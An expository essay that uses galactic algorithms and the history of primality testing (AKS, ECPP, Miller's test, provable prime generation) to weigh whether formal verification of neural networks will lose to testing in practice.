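# Galactic algorithms and the formal verification of neural networks: when a guarantee loses to testing

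## What a galactic algorithm is, and the warning drawn from it

A galactic algorithm is an algorithm with the best known theoretical performance that nobody uses, because its advantage appears only on inputs too large to occur in practice or because its complexity outweighs the gain. The AKS primality test is a standard example. It always determines correctly whether a whole number is prime, and it runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits. People who need primes still use other methods, such as the Miller–Rabin test, which is much faster but has a small chance of error.

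Formal verification of a neural network means proving, by computer, that the network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. Testing it means running it on some inputs and looking for failures, so the network could still fail on inputs that weren't tried. The proofs are real but take a lot of computation, which raises the suspicion that verification, like AKS, will be a guarantee that people respect but do not use. How fair that suspicion is depends first on what makes an algorithm galactic.

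### The name, and the size at which an algorithm starts to win

The computer scientist Richard Lipton introduced the idea in a blog post, *Galactic Algorithms* (2010), and credits his colleague Ken Regan with the name. The term describes algorithms that are major discoveries but will never run, at least "not on terrestrial data sets". Lipton did not mean it as an insult, and the first example on his list was his own method for finding approximate equilibria in games, whose running time is impractically long even for a modest approximation.

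Theorists compare algorithms by how the running time grows with the size of the input, $n$. They write $O(n)$ for a time that grows at most in proportion to $n$, $O(n^2)$ for one that grows at most as its square, and so on. This big-O notation drops constant factors, so $3n$ steps and $3{,}000{,}000n$ steps are both $O(n)$. The simplification lets a theorist predict, without running anything, which of two algorithms is faster once the input is large enough, but not how large the input must be.

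Suppose that algorithm A handles $n$ items in $n \log_2 n$ steps and algorithm B handles them in $100n$ steps. B has the better growth rate, $O(n)$ against $O(n \log n)$. But with a billion items, $\log_2 n$ is about 30, so A takes about 30 billion steps and B takes 100 billion. They take the same number of steps only when $\log_2 n$ reaches 100. This crossover size is $2^{100}$ items, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and no data set on Earth comes near it. If B's hidden constant were 1,000 instead of 100, the crossover would be $2^{1000}$, which has 302 digits. In a later post, *we believe a lot but can prove little* (2011), Lipton recalled a colleague who used to tell him that $\log n$ is bounded and that $\log\log n$ is 1. These statements are false, but they are a fair guide to how much a logarithmic improvement helps on a real machine.

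Constants of 100 are small by the standards of the field. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's work on graph minors gives polynomial-time algorithms for a wide range of questions about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The constants are so large that David Johnson, a theorist known for testing algorithms on real data, said that for any graph that fits in the known universe, one would prefer a running time equal to the number of points raised to the 70th power. Lipton also listed a sorting network by Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi, whose initials are also AKS, but it is unrelated to the primality test.

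The crossover also depends on the machine and on how much effort programmers have put into the rival method. Lipton's post listed fast matrix multiplication as galactic, including Volker Strassen's original method. Michael Mitzenmacher objected in the comments that his students programmed Strassen's method every year, and that it was clearly faster on matrices a few hundred rows wide if they switched back to the ordinary method for small blocks. Other readers replied that the students were comparing it with a naive version of the ordinary method. A version tuned to the memory and parallel arithmetic of modern processors runs perhaps ten times faster or more, so Strassen's method overtakes it only on much bigger matrices. Mitzenmacher accepted the point about tuning but still would not have put Strassen's method on the list.

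### What such algorithms are good for

An impractical algorithm may contain a technique that others can use in a practical one, or it may be the first of a series, each version needing less computation than the last. Lipton thought this happened all the time.

Better hardware can also make an impractical algorithm usable. Low-density parity-check codes are the usual example. They are error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors introduced in transmission. Robert Gallager devised them in his doctoral dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1960, and they performed much better than other codes of the time. But decoding them took too many rounds of calculation for the hardware of the day, so engineers largely ignored them. Turbo codes, which also rely on repeated rounds of decoding, appeared in 1993 and outperformed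 everything then in use. Researchers rediscovered Gallager's codes in 1996, and many applications use them today.

The remaining use of a galactic algorithm is to settle what is possible, since even an algorithm that nobody will ever run can disprove a conjectured limit. In 2010, Lipton gave the hypothetical example of an algorithm that solves the satisfiability problem in polynomial but enormous running time, which would settle the most famous open question in computer science. Nobody has found such an algorithm, but a result of the same kind appeared in October 2026.

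### The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis

The satisfiability problem, SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables makes a logical formula true. In $k$-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, each offering at most $k$ alternatives. Exhaustive search tries all $2^n$ assignments. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes an algorithm, published by Monien and Speckenmeyer in 1985, that solves 3-SAT in roughly $\varphi^n$ steps, where $\varphi$ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. The growth is still exponential, but for 100 variables the algorithm takes about $8 \times 10^{20}$ steps instead of $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

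In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that there is some constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. This is called the exponential-time hypothesis. Researchers then proved many results of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this other problem is hard too".

The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation by one of its models on October 26, 2026, in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with an algorithm that an internal version of the company's model Claude had found on October 16 without human input. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives OpenAI's bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation*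 (2026), a post on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. For every fixed $k$, the algorithm decides $k$-SAT with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, and it can count the satisfying assignments as well. Its running time is at most a fixed power of $n+m$ multiplied by

$$2^{C\,n\,\delta(n)}, \qquad \text{where } \delta(n) = \frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}$$

and $C$ is the hidden constant. The exponent is $n$ multiplied by that constant and by a factor, $\delta(n)$, that shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. So for large enough $n$ it falls below $cn$ for any constant $c$, and this is what the hypothesis had ruled out. But the factor shrinks very slowly. Even if the hidden constant were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the factor would still equal 1 at 65,536 variables, where the bound offers no gain over exhaustive search. It would reach one half only at $2^{256}$ variables.

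The true crossover is far higher. Szeider calculated it from the paper's own parameters in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the day after OpenAI's announcement. The version of the algorithm that attains the bound does exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. For the simpler version in the main text, the threshold is $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. The algorithm therefore tries every assignment on any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

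The speed-up is also limited in theory, because it generally does not carry over to other problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A programmer can translate any problem in NP into 3-SAT, but the translation adds variables. If a problem with $n$ items becomes a formula with $n^2$ variables, the new exponent is $n^2$ times the slowly shrinking factor, which for large $n$ is much more than the $n$ of a direct search. Fortnow points out that the best algorithms for Subset Sum and the Traveling Salesman problem still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ and $2^n$ steps. A 3-SAT algorithm could bring every problem in NP below exponential time only if its own exponent grew more slowly than any fixed power of $n$, which is a far stronger requirement. The hardness results that rested on the hypothesis have lost their support, though some of them may still be true.

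Practitioners solve SAT problems with conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses values for variables one by one and works out what each guess forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that excludes the combination of guesses responsible. CDCL takes exponential time in the worst case but handles many large practical formulas well. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow addressed the hope that some version of the new algorithm might help in practice and predicted, "It will never beat CDCL."

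### Networks, properties, tests and proofs

A neural network is a function built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In a rectified linear unit (ReLU), that function is $\max(0, z)$, which replaces a negative sum $z$ with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, so nobody can check it by reading it.

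Engineers can state a property over a region of inputs. *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* gives the general form of the problem as whether $\phi(f(x))$ holds for every $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$, where $f$ is the network, $\mathcal{X}$ is the region and $\phi$ is the property. For an image classifier, the region might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph of a stop sign by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the property might be that the classifier still outputs "stop sign".

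A network with one input and three ReLU units is enough to show how testing such a property differs from proving it:

$$g(x) = 10{,}000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.7000) - 20{,}000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.7001) + 10{,}000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.7002).$$

Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 0.5 for any $x$ between 0 and 1. This is false, because the output rises to 1 at $x = 0.7001$ and exceeds 0.5 on an interval 0.0001 wide. But a tester who tries 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1 gets an output of zero every time, and one who tries a thousand random inputs has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

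A proof would instead check every point where the largest value could occur. Each ReLU unit bends the graph at one point, and the graph is straight between bends, so the largest value must lie at a bend or at an end of the interval. Evaluating the network at 0, 0.7000, 0.7001, 0.7002 and 1 gives 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. These five values are enough to determine whether the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs, and here it fails at 0.7001. With other weights, the same five evaluations could have proved the property true.

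In this toy case the proof takes less work than the testing, but for large networks it takes more. Every ReLU unit is either off (its output is zero) or on, so $N$ units have up to $2^N$ combinations of off and on, each with its own linear piece to examine. A network of 300 units, tiny by current standards, has up to $2^{300}$. Some methods avoid examining most of the pieces, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the work in every case.

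Testers can also run an attack, which is a directed search for a failure. It typically uses the slope of the network's output to move an input, step by step, towards a wrong answer. Attacks find failures that random inputs would almost never hit, but a failure may still exist when an attack finds nothing.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) distinguishes verification from other techniques by requiring a provable guarantee for its result. The strictest kind of guarantee in the survey either confirms that a property holds or gives a counterexample. Others bound the true answer from above or below, and some of these keep tightening the bounds for as long as the computer runs. When a full proof is too hard, a statistical guarantee gives a numerical limit on the error in the claim. A method that samples inputs at random can therefore offer a guarantee if someone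 has proved how often it goes wrong.

### The warning as an argument

The suspicion about verification has four premises.

1. The stronger guarantee costs far more. For a prime number the cost is computing time. For a network it may also include limits on the network's size or design.
2. The cheap method errs so rarely that its users lose nothing. This depends on how often errors happen and on how much harm a single error does.
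3. Users therefore take the cheap method even when the guarantee is available.
4. Verification stands to the testing of networks as AKS stands to Miller–Rabin.

If all four premises hold, engineers will keep testing their networks and will have roughly as little use for verification as a programmer who needs a large prime has for AKS. Premises 1 to 3 describe a pattern that the history of primality testing is supposed to show, and premise 4 applies it to networks. The analogy could hold in one respect and fail in another. For instance, proofs about networks might take a great deal of computation, while the errors that testing misses are harmful.

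No one appears to have made this comparison in print for neural networks. The closest precedent concerns ordinary software. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that program verification was bound to fail. Lipton later wrote about galactic algorithms. Their main reason was sociological: mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read, discuss, rework and use its proof, and nobody will do that for a long mechanical verification of a program. They also cited Michael Rabin's primality test (Miller–Rabin). For very large numbers, the classical methods took enormous amounts of computing time, while Rabin's test quickly gave an answer that was very probably correct. They used the example to illustrate the view that a long proof is only probably correct anyway, not as a model for testing programs.

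An earlier version of the paper, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis's *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, comes close to premise 3. They wrote that when the choice is between a very good algorithm that is proved but hard to understand and a straightforward one without a proof, "the complex algorithm invariably loses". Their evidence was an anecdote in which Jim Morris put a fast, proved pattern-matching algorithm into Berkeley's text editor, and a system programmer who did not understand it replaced it with a much slower one. The proved algorithm lost because it was hard to understand, which is a different reason from the one in premise 3.

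More recent critics have made parts of the same argument about AI without mentioning primes. *Formal Verification is Overrated* is a talk by the maintainer of Hypothesis, a testing library with about a million users. The speaker likes verification as one tool among several but holds that even a small model of a few billion parameters is far too large for current tools, and that proofs which treat a computer's rounded arithmetic as exact are irrelevant to the model that runs. An essay on the Alignment Forum, *limitations on formal verification for ai safety*, argues that we should not hope to prove a failure rate of zero for complex AI systems in the physical world, because no engineered system has such a proof. Both critics mainly argue that the guarantee is out of reach, whereas the warning is that users would decline it even if they could have it.

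In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues start from nearly the same contrast as the warning, between intractable formal verification and sampling without guarantees, and look for a method in between. Theirs samples inputs, checks at each one whether small changes alter the network's answer, and derives a probabilistic guarantee about the network as a whole. The number of samples it needs does not depend on the number of input dimensions.

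## Proving that a number is prime: AKS and its rivals

The warning about verification follows a pattern seen in primality testing, which cryptographers use most. A 2,048-bit key for RSA, a widely used encryption and signature system, contains two secret primes of 1,024 bits (309 decimal digits) each. Proving that a number of that size is prime by dividing it by every integer up to its square root would take about $10^{154}$ steps, so a proof requires a faster method.

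Before 2002, every efficient primality test had a limitation. Gary Miller's 1976 test relied on an unproved hypothesis. The tests of Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen and of Michael Rabin made random choices and could show only that a number was very probably prime. In 1983 Leonard Adleman, Carl Pomerance and Robert Rumely found a method that gave proofs, but its running time was slightly worse than polynomial. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena first circulated the algorithm that carries their initials, AKS, in August 2002 and published it in *PRIMES is in P* (2004). It proves whether a number is prime in polynomial time. It is also deterministic, meaning that it makes no random choices, and needs no unproved assumption.

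### An identity that only primes satisfy

AKS extends a fact that Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640. If $n$ is prime, then $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder on division by $n$ for every whole number $a$, which is written $a^n \equiv a \pmod n$. Some composite numbers also satisfy this condition for every $a$, the smallest being $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$, so satisfying it doesn't prove that a number is prime.

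The corresponding condition for polynomials has no such exceptions. For any $a$ that shares no factor with $n$, the number $n$ is prime if and only if

$$(X+a)^n \equiv X^n + a \pmod n.$$

Here $X$ is a symbol without a value, and the two sides agree when their coefficients match, power by power, modulo $n$. Take $a = 1$ and $n = 5$:

$$(X+1)^5 = X^5 + 5X^4 + 10X^3 + 10X^2 + 5X + 1.$$

All the middle coefficients of $(X+1)^5$ are multiples of 5, so modulo 5 only $X^5 + 1$ remains. For $n = 6$ the middle coefficients are 6, 15, 20, 15 and 6. Since 6 does not divide 15 or 20, the identity $(X+1)^n \equiv X^n + 1 \pmod n$ fails.

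As a test this would never err, but it is useless as it stands, because $(X+a)^n$ has $n+1$ coefficients and expanding it takes longer than trial division. AKS therefore keeps only the remainder on division by $X^r - 1$, for some small $r$. This amounts to replacing $X^r$ with 1. Exponents then wrap around like the hours on a clock, and no polynomial needs more than $r$ coefficients. The condition becomes

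$$(X+a)^n \equiv X^n + a \pmod{X^r - 1,\; n}.$$

Primes satisfy this condition for every $r$ and every $a$. Some composites satisfy it too, because the shortened polynomials contain less information. When $r = 1$, for example, $X$ becomes 1 and the condition reduces to Fermat's for the number $a+1$, which the composite number 561 satisfies for every $a$. So $r$ has to be large enough for the test to rule out every composite, but small enough to compute with.

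### The steps, and 31 as an example

In what follows $\log n$ is the logarithm to base 2, roughly the number of bits in $n$. The order of $n$ modulo $r$ is the smallest $k \geq 1$ for which $n^k \equiv 1 \pmod r$. Euler's function $\varphi(r)$ counts the numbers from 1 to $r$ that share no factor with $r$. Given $n$, AKS goes through these steps:

1. If $n$ is a perfect power, such as $7^3$, it is composite.
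2. Find the smallest $r$ for which the order of $n$ modulo $r$ is greater than $(\log n)^2$.
3. If some $a \leq r$ has a factor in common with $n$ other than 1 and $n$ itself, $n$ is composite.
4. If $n \leq r$, it is prime. This can happen only for $n$ up to 5,690,034.
5. For every $a$ from 1 to $\sqrt{\varphi(r)}\,\log n$, check the shortened congruence. If it fails for any of them, $n$ is composite.
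6. Otherwise $n$ is prime.

For $n = 31$, $\log n$ is about 4.95 and its square about 24.5, so the order has to be at least 25. The order can never exceed $\varphi(r)$, which is at most 22 for every $r$ below 29. At $r = 29$, 31 leaves remainder 2, and the powers of 2 first return to 1 modulo 29 at the 28th. So $r$ is 29. None of the numbers up to 29 shares a factor with 31, and 31 is larger than $r$, so the algorithm reaches step 5. Since $\sqrt{28} \times 4.95$ is about 26.2, there are 26 congruences to check. $X^{31}$ wraps around to $X^2$, so they read

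$$(X+a)^{31} \equiv X^2 + a \pmod{X^{29} - 1,\; 31}, \qquad a = 1, 2, \ldots, 26.$$

All 26 hold, and 31 is prime. Trial division needs three steps for the same result, by 2, 3 and 5.

### Why a number that passes must be prime

Suppose that $n$ has passed, and let $p$ be a suitable prime factor of it. Agrawal and colleagues call a number $m$ introspective for a polynomial $f$ if

$$f(X)^m \equiv f(X^m) \pmod{X^r - 1,\; p}.$$

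If $n$ passes the checks in step 5, both $p$ and $n/p$ are introspective for each $X + a$. The product of two numbers that are introspective for a polynomial is also introspective for it, and a number that is introspective for two polynomials is introspective for their product. A short list of checks therefore yields a large family of exponents, each introspective for every polynomial in another large family.

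The rest of the proof is a counting argument. Let $t$ be the number of different remainders modulo $r$ among the exponents $(n/p)^i p^j$. The choice of $r$ in step 2 makes $t$ greater than $(\log n)^2$. More than $n^{\sqrt{t}}$ products of the polynomials $X + a$ are then distinct in a certain finite field.

But there can't be that many if $n$ is not a power of $p$. In that case, two different exponents in the family, $m_1$ and $m_2$, both at most $n^{\sqrt{t}}$, leave the same remainder modulo $r$. Every polynomial counted is then a solution of $Y^{m_1} = Y^{m_2}$, and a polynomial equation in a field has no more solutions than its degree. This is a contradiction, so $n$ must be a power of $p$. Step 1 has already excluded the higher powers, so $n = p$.

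This count is why the algorithm needs a large order modulo $r$ and many values of $a$, both of which make it slower. With a smaller order or fewer values, the lower bound might not exceed the upper one, and there would be no contradiction.

### The load for a 1,024-bit number

At 1,024 bits, $(\log n)^2$ is about 1,048,576. The order modulo $r$ is always less than $r$, so $r$ has to be above one million. The elementary part of the theory guarantees only that $r$ is at most $(\log n)^5$, or about $10^{15}$. Schoof (2008) notes in *Four primality testing algorithms* that, in practice, it is easy to find a suitable $r$ close to the smallest possible size.

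Each polynomial has about a million coefficients of 128 bytes, or 134 megabytes in total. There is one congruence for each of the roughly $1{,}024 \times 1{,}024$ values of $a$, or about a million congruences. Each one requires raising $X + a$ to the power $n$, which takes about 1,024 steps of repeated squaring. For a prime input, the computer has to check every congruence, which takes more than a billion squarings of a 134-megabyte polynomial.

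Agrawal and colleagues discuss a conjecture that, if true, could remove most of this work. Under it, checking a single congruence, for $X - 1$, would be enough, with $r$ no larger than $4 \log n$. For a 1,024-bit number, the test would use polynomials of about half a megabyte, which an ordinary computer could handle easily. Others had verified the conjecture for $r$ up to 100 and $n$ up to $10^{10}$, but Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance gave a heuristic argument that it is false, though some variant may be true.

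### Running times, proved and measured

Step 5 dominates the running time. It involves about $\sqrt{r}\,\log n$ congruences, each with about $\log n$ multiplications, and a fast multiplication takes time roughly proportional to the size of the polynomial, $r \log n$ bits. Together these come to $r^{3/2} (\log n)^3$, ignoring small factors. The exponent in the final bound depends on how small an $r$ the theory can guarantee:

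- The elementary bound of $(\log n)^5$ gives a running time of about $(\log n)^{10.5}$.
- A deep result of Étienne Fouvry on the factors of $q - 1$ for primes $q$ brings $r$ down to the order of $(\log n)^3$ and the exponent to 7.5.
- If primes $q$ for which $2q + 1$ is also prime are as common as number theorists expect, $r$ is about $(\log n)^2$ and the exponent is 6.

The first version, from 2002, had a proved exponent of 12, according to *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm* on PrimePages, an online reference on primes. Lenstra and Pomerance soon changed the algorithm and proved an exponent of 6 without relying on any conjecture. Pedro Berrizbeitia, Qi Cheng and Daniel Bernstein reached an exponent of 4 by allowing some random choices in the search for a proof. Bernstein also collected improvements by many people that cut the constants by a factor of at least two million. PrimePages remarked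 that these constants, which the exponents leave out, make all the difference in actual use.

Crandall and Papadopoulos (2003), in *On the implementation of AKS-class primality tests*, measured how large those constants still were. Their implementation of a variant by Lenstra took about a day on a 1 GHz Apple G4 computer to prove a 30-digit number prime. The time grew as they expected, at roughly $1{,}000\,(\ln n)^6$ clock cycles, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. At 1,024 bits, this formula gives about 4,000 years on the same machine. The congruences are independent, so a thousand such machines could finish in about four years, and current processors would need much less time. Bernstein had just used a faster relative of AKS to settle whether a number of about 300 digits was prime, in roughly a day on an 800 MHz processor. So in 2003 the best relatives of AKS could already handle numbers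 of nearly cryptographic size, but a day per prime is too slow for generating keys.

Their experiment was also not fully rigorous, because it used floating-point arithmetic to multiply large numbers quickly. This arithmetic rounds its results, and a rounding error could in principle have made the answer wrong. The algorithm is meant to give a proof, but a program that implements it does so only if its arithmetic is also correct. They wrote that they "live in a state of sin", and suggested letting the rounded calculation run ahead while a slower one with exact integers confirmed its results.

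In *On some polynomial-time primality algorithms*, a thesis on AKS and the version by Lenstra and Pomerance, Gauthier Umaña (2008) described AKS as very important in theory but not used in practice. Schoof reported the same year that people who wanted to prove a number prime relied on older methods, and could routinely do so for numbers of several thousand digits. Those methods either had no polynomial bound on their running time or were not deterministic.

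### Certificates and elliptic curves

A primality proof can take the form of a certificate, data that may be hard to find but that anyone can check quickly. Vaughan Pratt observed in 1974 that every prime has a short one. For 31, it consists of the number 3 and the factorisation $30 = 2 \times 3 \times 5$. The checker computes four powers modulo 31:

$$3^{30} \equiv 1, \quad 3^{15} \equiv 30, \quad 3^{10} \equiv 25, \quad 3^{6} \equiv 16.$$

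The first value shows that the powers of 3 return to 1 after 30 steps, and the other three show that they do not return sooner. The powers therefore produce 30 different remainders, none of which shares a factor with 31. Since there are only 30 nonzero remainders, no number from 1 to 30 shares a factor with 31, so 31 is prime. Checking these values takes far less work than checking the 26 polynomial congruences of AKS. Finding the certificate is difficult because it requires the factors of $n - 1$, which nobody can find for a typical 1,024-bit number.

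Elliptic curve primality proving, or ECPP, gets around this by replacing $n - 1$ with a number that the prover can change. An elliptic curve modulo a prime $p$ consists of the solutions of an equation $y^2 = x^3 + bx + c$, together with one extra point, $O$. Any two points can be added to get a third, and $O$ acts as zero. The number of points depends on $b$ and $c$, but Helmut Hasse proved in the 1930s that it is always within $2\sqrt{p}$ of $p + 1$. If the number of points on one curve is hard to factor, the prover can try another curve.

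To prove that $n$ is prime, the program chooses a curve modulo $n$ and computes the number of points, $m$, that the curve would have if $n$ were prime. It then removes the small factors of $m$, leaving a number $q$. If $q$ does not look prime or is not greater than $(n^{1/4} + 1)^2$, the program moves on to the next curve. Otherwise, it looks for a point $P$ such that adding $m$ copies of $P$ gives $O$, while adding $m/q$ copies gives a point that is not $O$ modulo any factor of $n$.

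Such a point proves $n$ prime if $q$ is prime. If $n$ were composite, it would have a prime factor $p$ no greater than $\sqrt{n}$. By Hasse's theorem, the curve modulo $p$ would have at most $(\sqrt{p} + 1)^2$ points, which is fewer than $q$. But adding $m/q$ copies of $P$ gives a point whose multiples return to $O$ only after $q$ steps, so the curve must have at least $q$ points. So $n$ has no such factor. The program then repeats the procedure to prove that $q$ is prime, and continues with smaller and smaller numbers until one is small enough to check by trial division. The certificate is the list of curves, points and values of $q$.

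Shafi Goldwasser and Joe Kilian published a primality test based on elliptic curves in 1986, and A. O. L. Atkin developed a faster version that uses curves whose sizes are easy to calculate. The running time is heuristic because it depends on finding curves whose size is a large prime multiplied by small factors. The sizes all lie in an interval around $n + 1$, about $4\sqrt{n}$ wide, and nobody has proved that such an interval always contains enough numbers of this form. Number theorists expect that it does. If they are right, the fastest version takes about $(\log n)^4$ time, and checking the certificate takes at most about $(\log n)^3$. Adleman and Ming-Deh Huang later used more complicated curves to prove an expected polynomial time for every input, but practitioners stayed with Atkin's version.

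If the expectation were wrong for some prime, ECPP would run for a long time on it. It would not declare a composite number prime, because the certificate is a complete proof regardless of how the program found it. ECPP therefore lacks a guarantee about its running time, which is a much smaller concession for a user who wants a proof than the Miller–Rabin test's lack of a guarantee that its answer is correct.

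The 1983 method of Adleman, Pomerance and Rumely, which later authors improved and which is now usually called the cyclotomic test, gives up even less. It has a deterministic version with a proved running time of

$$(\log n)^{c \log\log\log n}$$

for some constant $c$. The exponent grows without limit, so this is not polynomial. But with natural logarithms $\log\log\log n$ is only about 1.9 for a 1,024-bit number, and it doubles only when $n$ has about two quintillion digits. Here the algorithm with the worse growth rate is the practical one, as in the examples of galactic algorithms.

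ECPP has since proved much larger primes than AKS has. In 2023 Andreas Enge used it to prove that the number written as 86,453 ones in a row is prime, the largest ECPP proof up to that time. Twenty years earlier, Crandall and Papadopoulos had estimated that a newer variant of AKS might prove the primality of a random 100,000-digit prime in about $10^{24}$ operations, which was also their estimate of all the computing in human history up to then. PrimePages once called it plausible that a variant of AKS "may soon compete in practice with ECPP", but this did not happen.

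AKS therefore lost to other methods of proof as well as to tests. People who wanted a proof already had faster ways to get one, so the neglect of AKS doesn't show that people decline a proof when they can have one, and this weakens the story behind the warning. AKS added a worst-case guarantee on the running time, which hardly anyone with an actual number to prove prime needed.

### Building a prime together with its proof

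A cryptographer who generates a key can use any secret prime of the right length, provided that it is random enough. The cryptographer can therefore build a number that is easy to prove prime, rather than having to prove that a particular number is prime.

The usual method rests on a theorem that Henry Pocklington published in 1914. Suppose that $q$ is a known prime, that $n - 1$ is a multiple of $q$, and that $q$ is greater than $\sqrt{n}$. If some $a$ satisfies

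$$a^{n-1} \equiv 1 \pmod n \quad \text{and} \quad \gcd\!\left(a^{(n-1)/q} - 1,\; n\right) = 1,$$

where gcd is the greatest common divisor, then $n$ is prime. The reason is that the two conditions force $q$ to divide $p - 1$ for every prime factor $p$ of $n$. Every prime factor is then greater than $q$, hence greater than $\sqrt{n}$, and a composite number always has one that is not.

With $q = 31$, the first five candidates $2k \times 31 + 1$ are 63, 125, 187, 249 and 311. The first four are composite. For 311 and $a = 2$, the power $2^{310}$ leaves remainder 1, while $2^{10} - 1$ leaves 90, which shares no factor with 311. So 311 is prime, and it can serve as $q$ for a prime of up to about 96,000. Each round roughly doubles the number of digits. A program that starts from a 32-bit prime confirmed by trial division reaches 1,024 bits in about five rounds. The values of $q$ and $a$ from each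 round form the certificate.

John Shawe-Taylor described a method of this kind in 1986. Ueli Maurer's version, published in 1995, also chooses the length of $q$ at random, imitating the size of the largest prime factor of a random number, so its primes are spread almost evenly over all primes of the required length. It takes only slightly longer than searching for a probable prime, a number that has passed a test that all primes and few composites pass.

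FIPS 186-5, the US standard for digital signatures, allows RSA keys made from either provable or probable primes. Its construction for provable primes is based on Shawe-Taylor's. The international standard on generating primes (ISO/IEC, 2020) likewise describes both probabilistic tests, which can accept a composite number, and methods with certificates. It calls the methods with certificates deterministic, even though they use random bits internally, because their output is always correct.

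These constructions are a better test of premise 3, that users choose the faster method even when the guarantee is available. A proof here takes little extra time, yet much cryptographic software still generates probable primes. This is a fairer argument for the warning than the neglect of AKS, because the time a proof takes can't explain that choice. The constructions work only for a prime that the user makes, so someone who receives a number from elsewhere still has to test it or prove it prime by another method.

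### Miller's test and the Riemann hypothesis

Miller's test of 1976 repeats a quick check, the strong probable prime test, using every number up to a limit as a "base". Rabin's later version uses a few randomly chosen bases instead, so its result depends on chance. Every prime passes the check for every base, so Miller's test is correct only if every composite number fails for at least one base up to the limit.

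The bases for which a composite $n$ passes the test all belong to a proper subgroup, a set of remainders modulo $n$ that contains the product of any two of its members but leaves out some of the remainders that share no factor with $n$. If the test tries every base up to a limit, that limit must therefore be high enough that no such set contains all of those bases. Eric Bach proved that $2(\ln n)^2$ is high enough if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true.

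The original Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for $s > 1$ is

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p\ \text{prime}} \frac{1}{1 - p^{-s}}.$$

Mathematicians extend the function to complex values of $s$. The hypothesis is that, apart from a known set of trivial zeros, the extended function is zero only where the real part of $s$ is $\tfrac12$. A Dirichlet L-function is the same sum with a weight $\chi(n)$ on each term, where the weights repeat with a fixed period and satisfy $\chi(mn) = \chi(m)\chi(n)$. The generalized hypothesis is the corresponding statement for all of these functions. Some older papers call it the extended Riemann hypothesis.

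Schoof shows that Miller's test depends on the generalized Riemann hypothesis only for quadratic weights. For a prime $p$, such a weight is 0 if $p$ divides $n$, and otherwise $+1$ if $n$ is a square modulo $p$ and $-1$ if it is not. The location of the zeros limits how large the smallest $n$ with weight $-1$ can be. If a composite number has two different prime factors, weights of this kind lead to a small base for which the number fails the test. A separate argument that doesn't use the hypothesis covers numbers with a repeated prime factor.

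PrimePages' *Miller's test* says that a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis would provide a "powerful test for primality". Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on November 20, 2026, having found it with Claude, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports computer checks that confirmed it. The proof covers all Dirichlet L-functions, which is more than Miller's test requires. AKS is therefore no longer the only deterministic polynomial-time test that rests on no unproved assumption. With fast multiplication, Miller's test takes time of about $(\log n)^4$, compared with the exponent of 6 that Lenstra and Pomerance proved for their version of AKS.

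| Method | Exponent of $\log n$ | What remains unproved | Certificate that is faster to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKS, 2004 version | 7.5 | nothing | no |
| Lenstra and Pomerance's version | 6 | nothing | no |
| ECPP, fastest version | 4 | the running time | yes |
| Miller's test | 4 | nothing since November 2026; before that, correctness | no |

For a 1,024-bit number, $\ln n$ is about 710, and Bach's limit is about 1,008,000 bases. Each base takes about 1,024 squarings, so the whole test takes about a billion squarings, nearly the same number as AKS. But Miller's test squares single 1,024-bit numbers, whereas AKS squares polynomials with a million coefficients of that size.

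Composite bases need not be tested, because if all the primes below the limit belonged to the subgroup, so would their products, and hence every number below the limit. This leaves about 79,000 prime bases. At 4,000 bases a second, a realistic speed for one core of a current processor, testing every base takes about four minutes, and testing only the primes takes about 20 seconds. An unconditional proof for a number of cryptographic size is therefore a short calculation.

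Even so, practice has little reason to change. Two weeks after the announcement, the cryptographer Sophie Schmieg wrote in *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (Key Material, 2026) that the short answer to what the result means for cryptography is "nothing at all". Key generation relies on a much older fact about the distribution of primes, the prime number theorem of 1896. It implies that about one number in 710 near $2^{1024}$ is prime, so a program that tries random odd numbers finds a prime after about 355 attempts on average.

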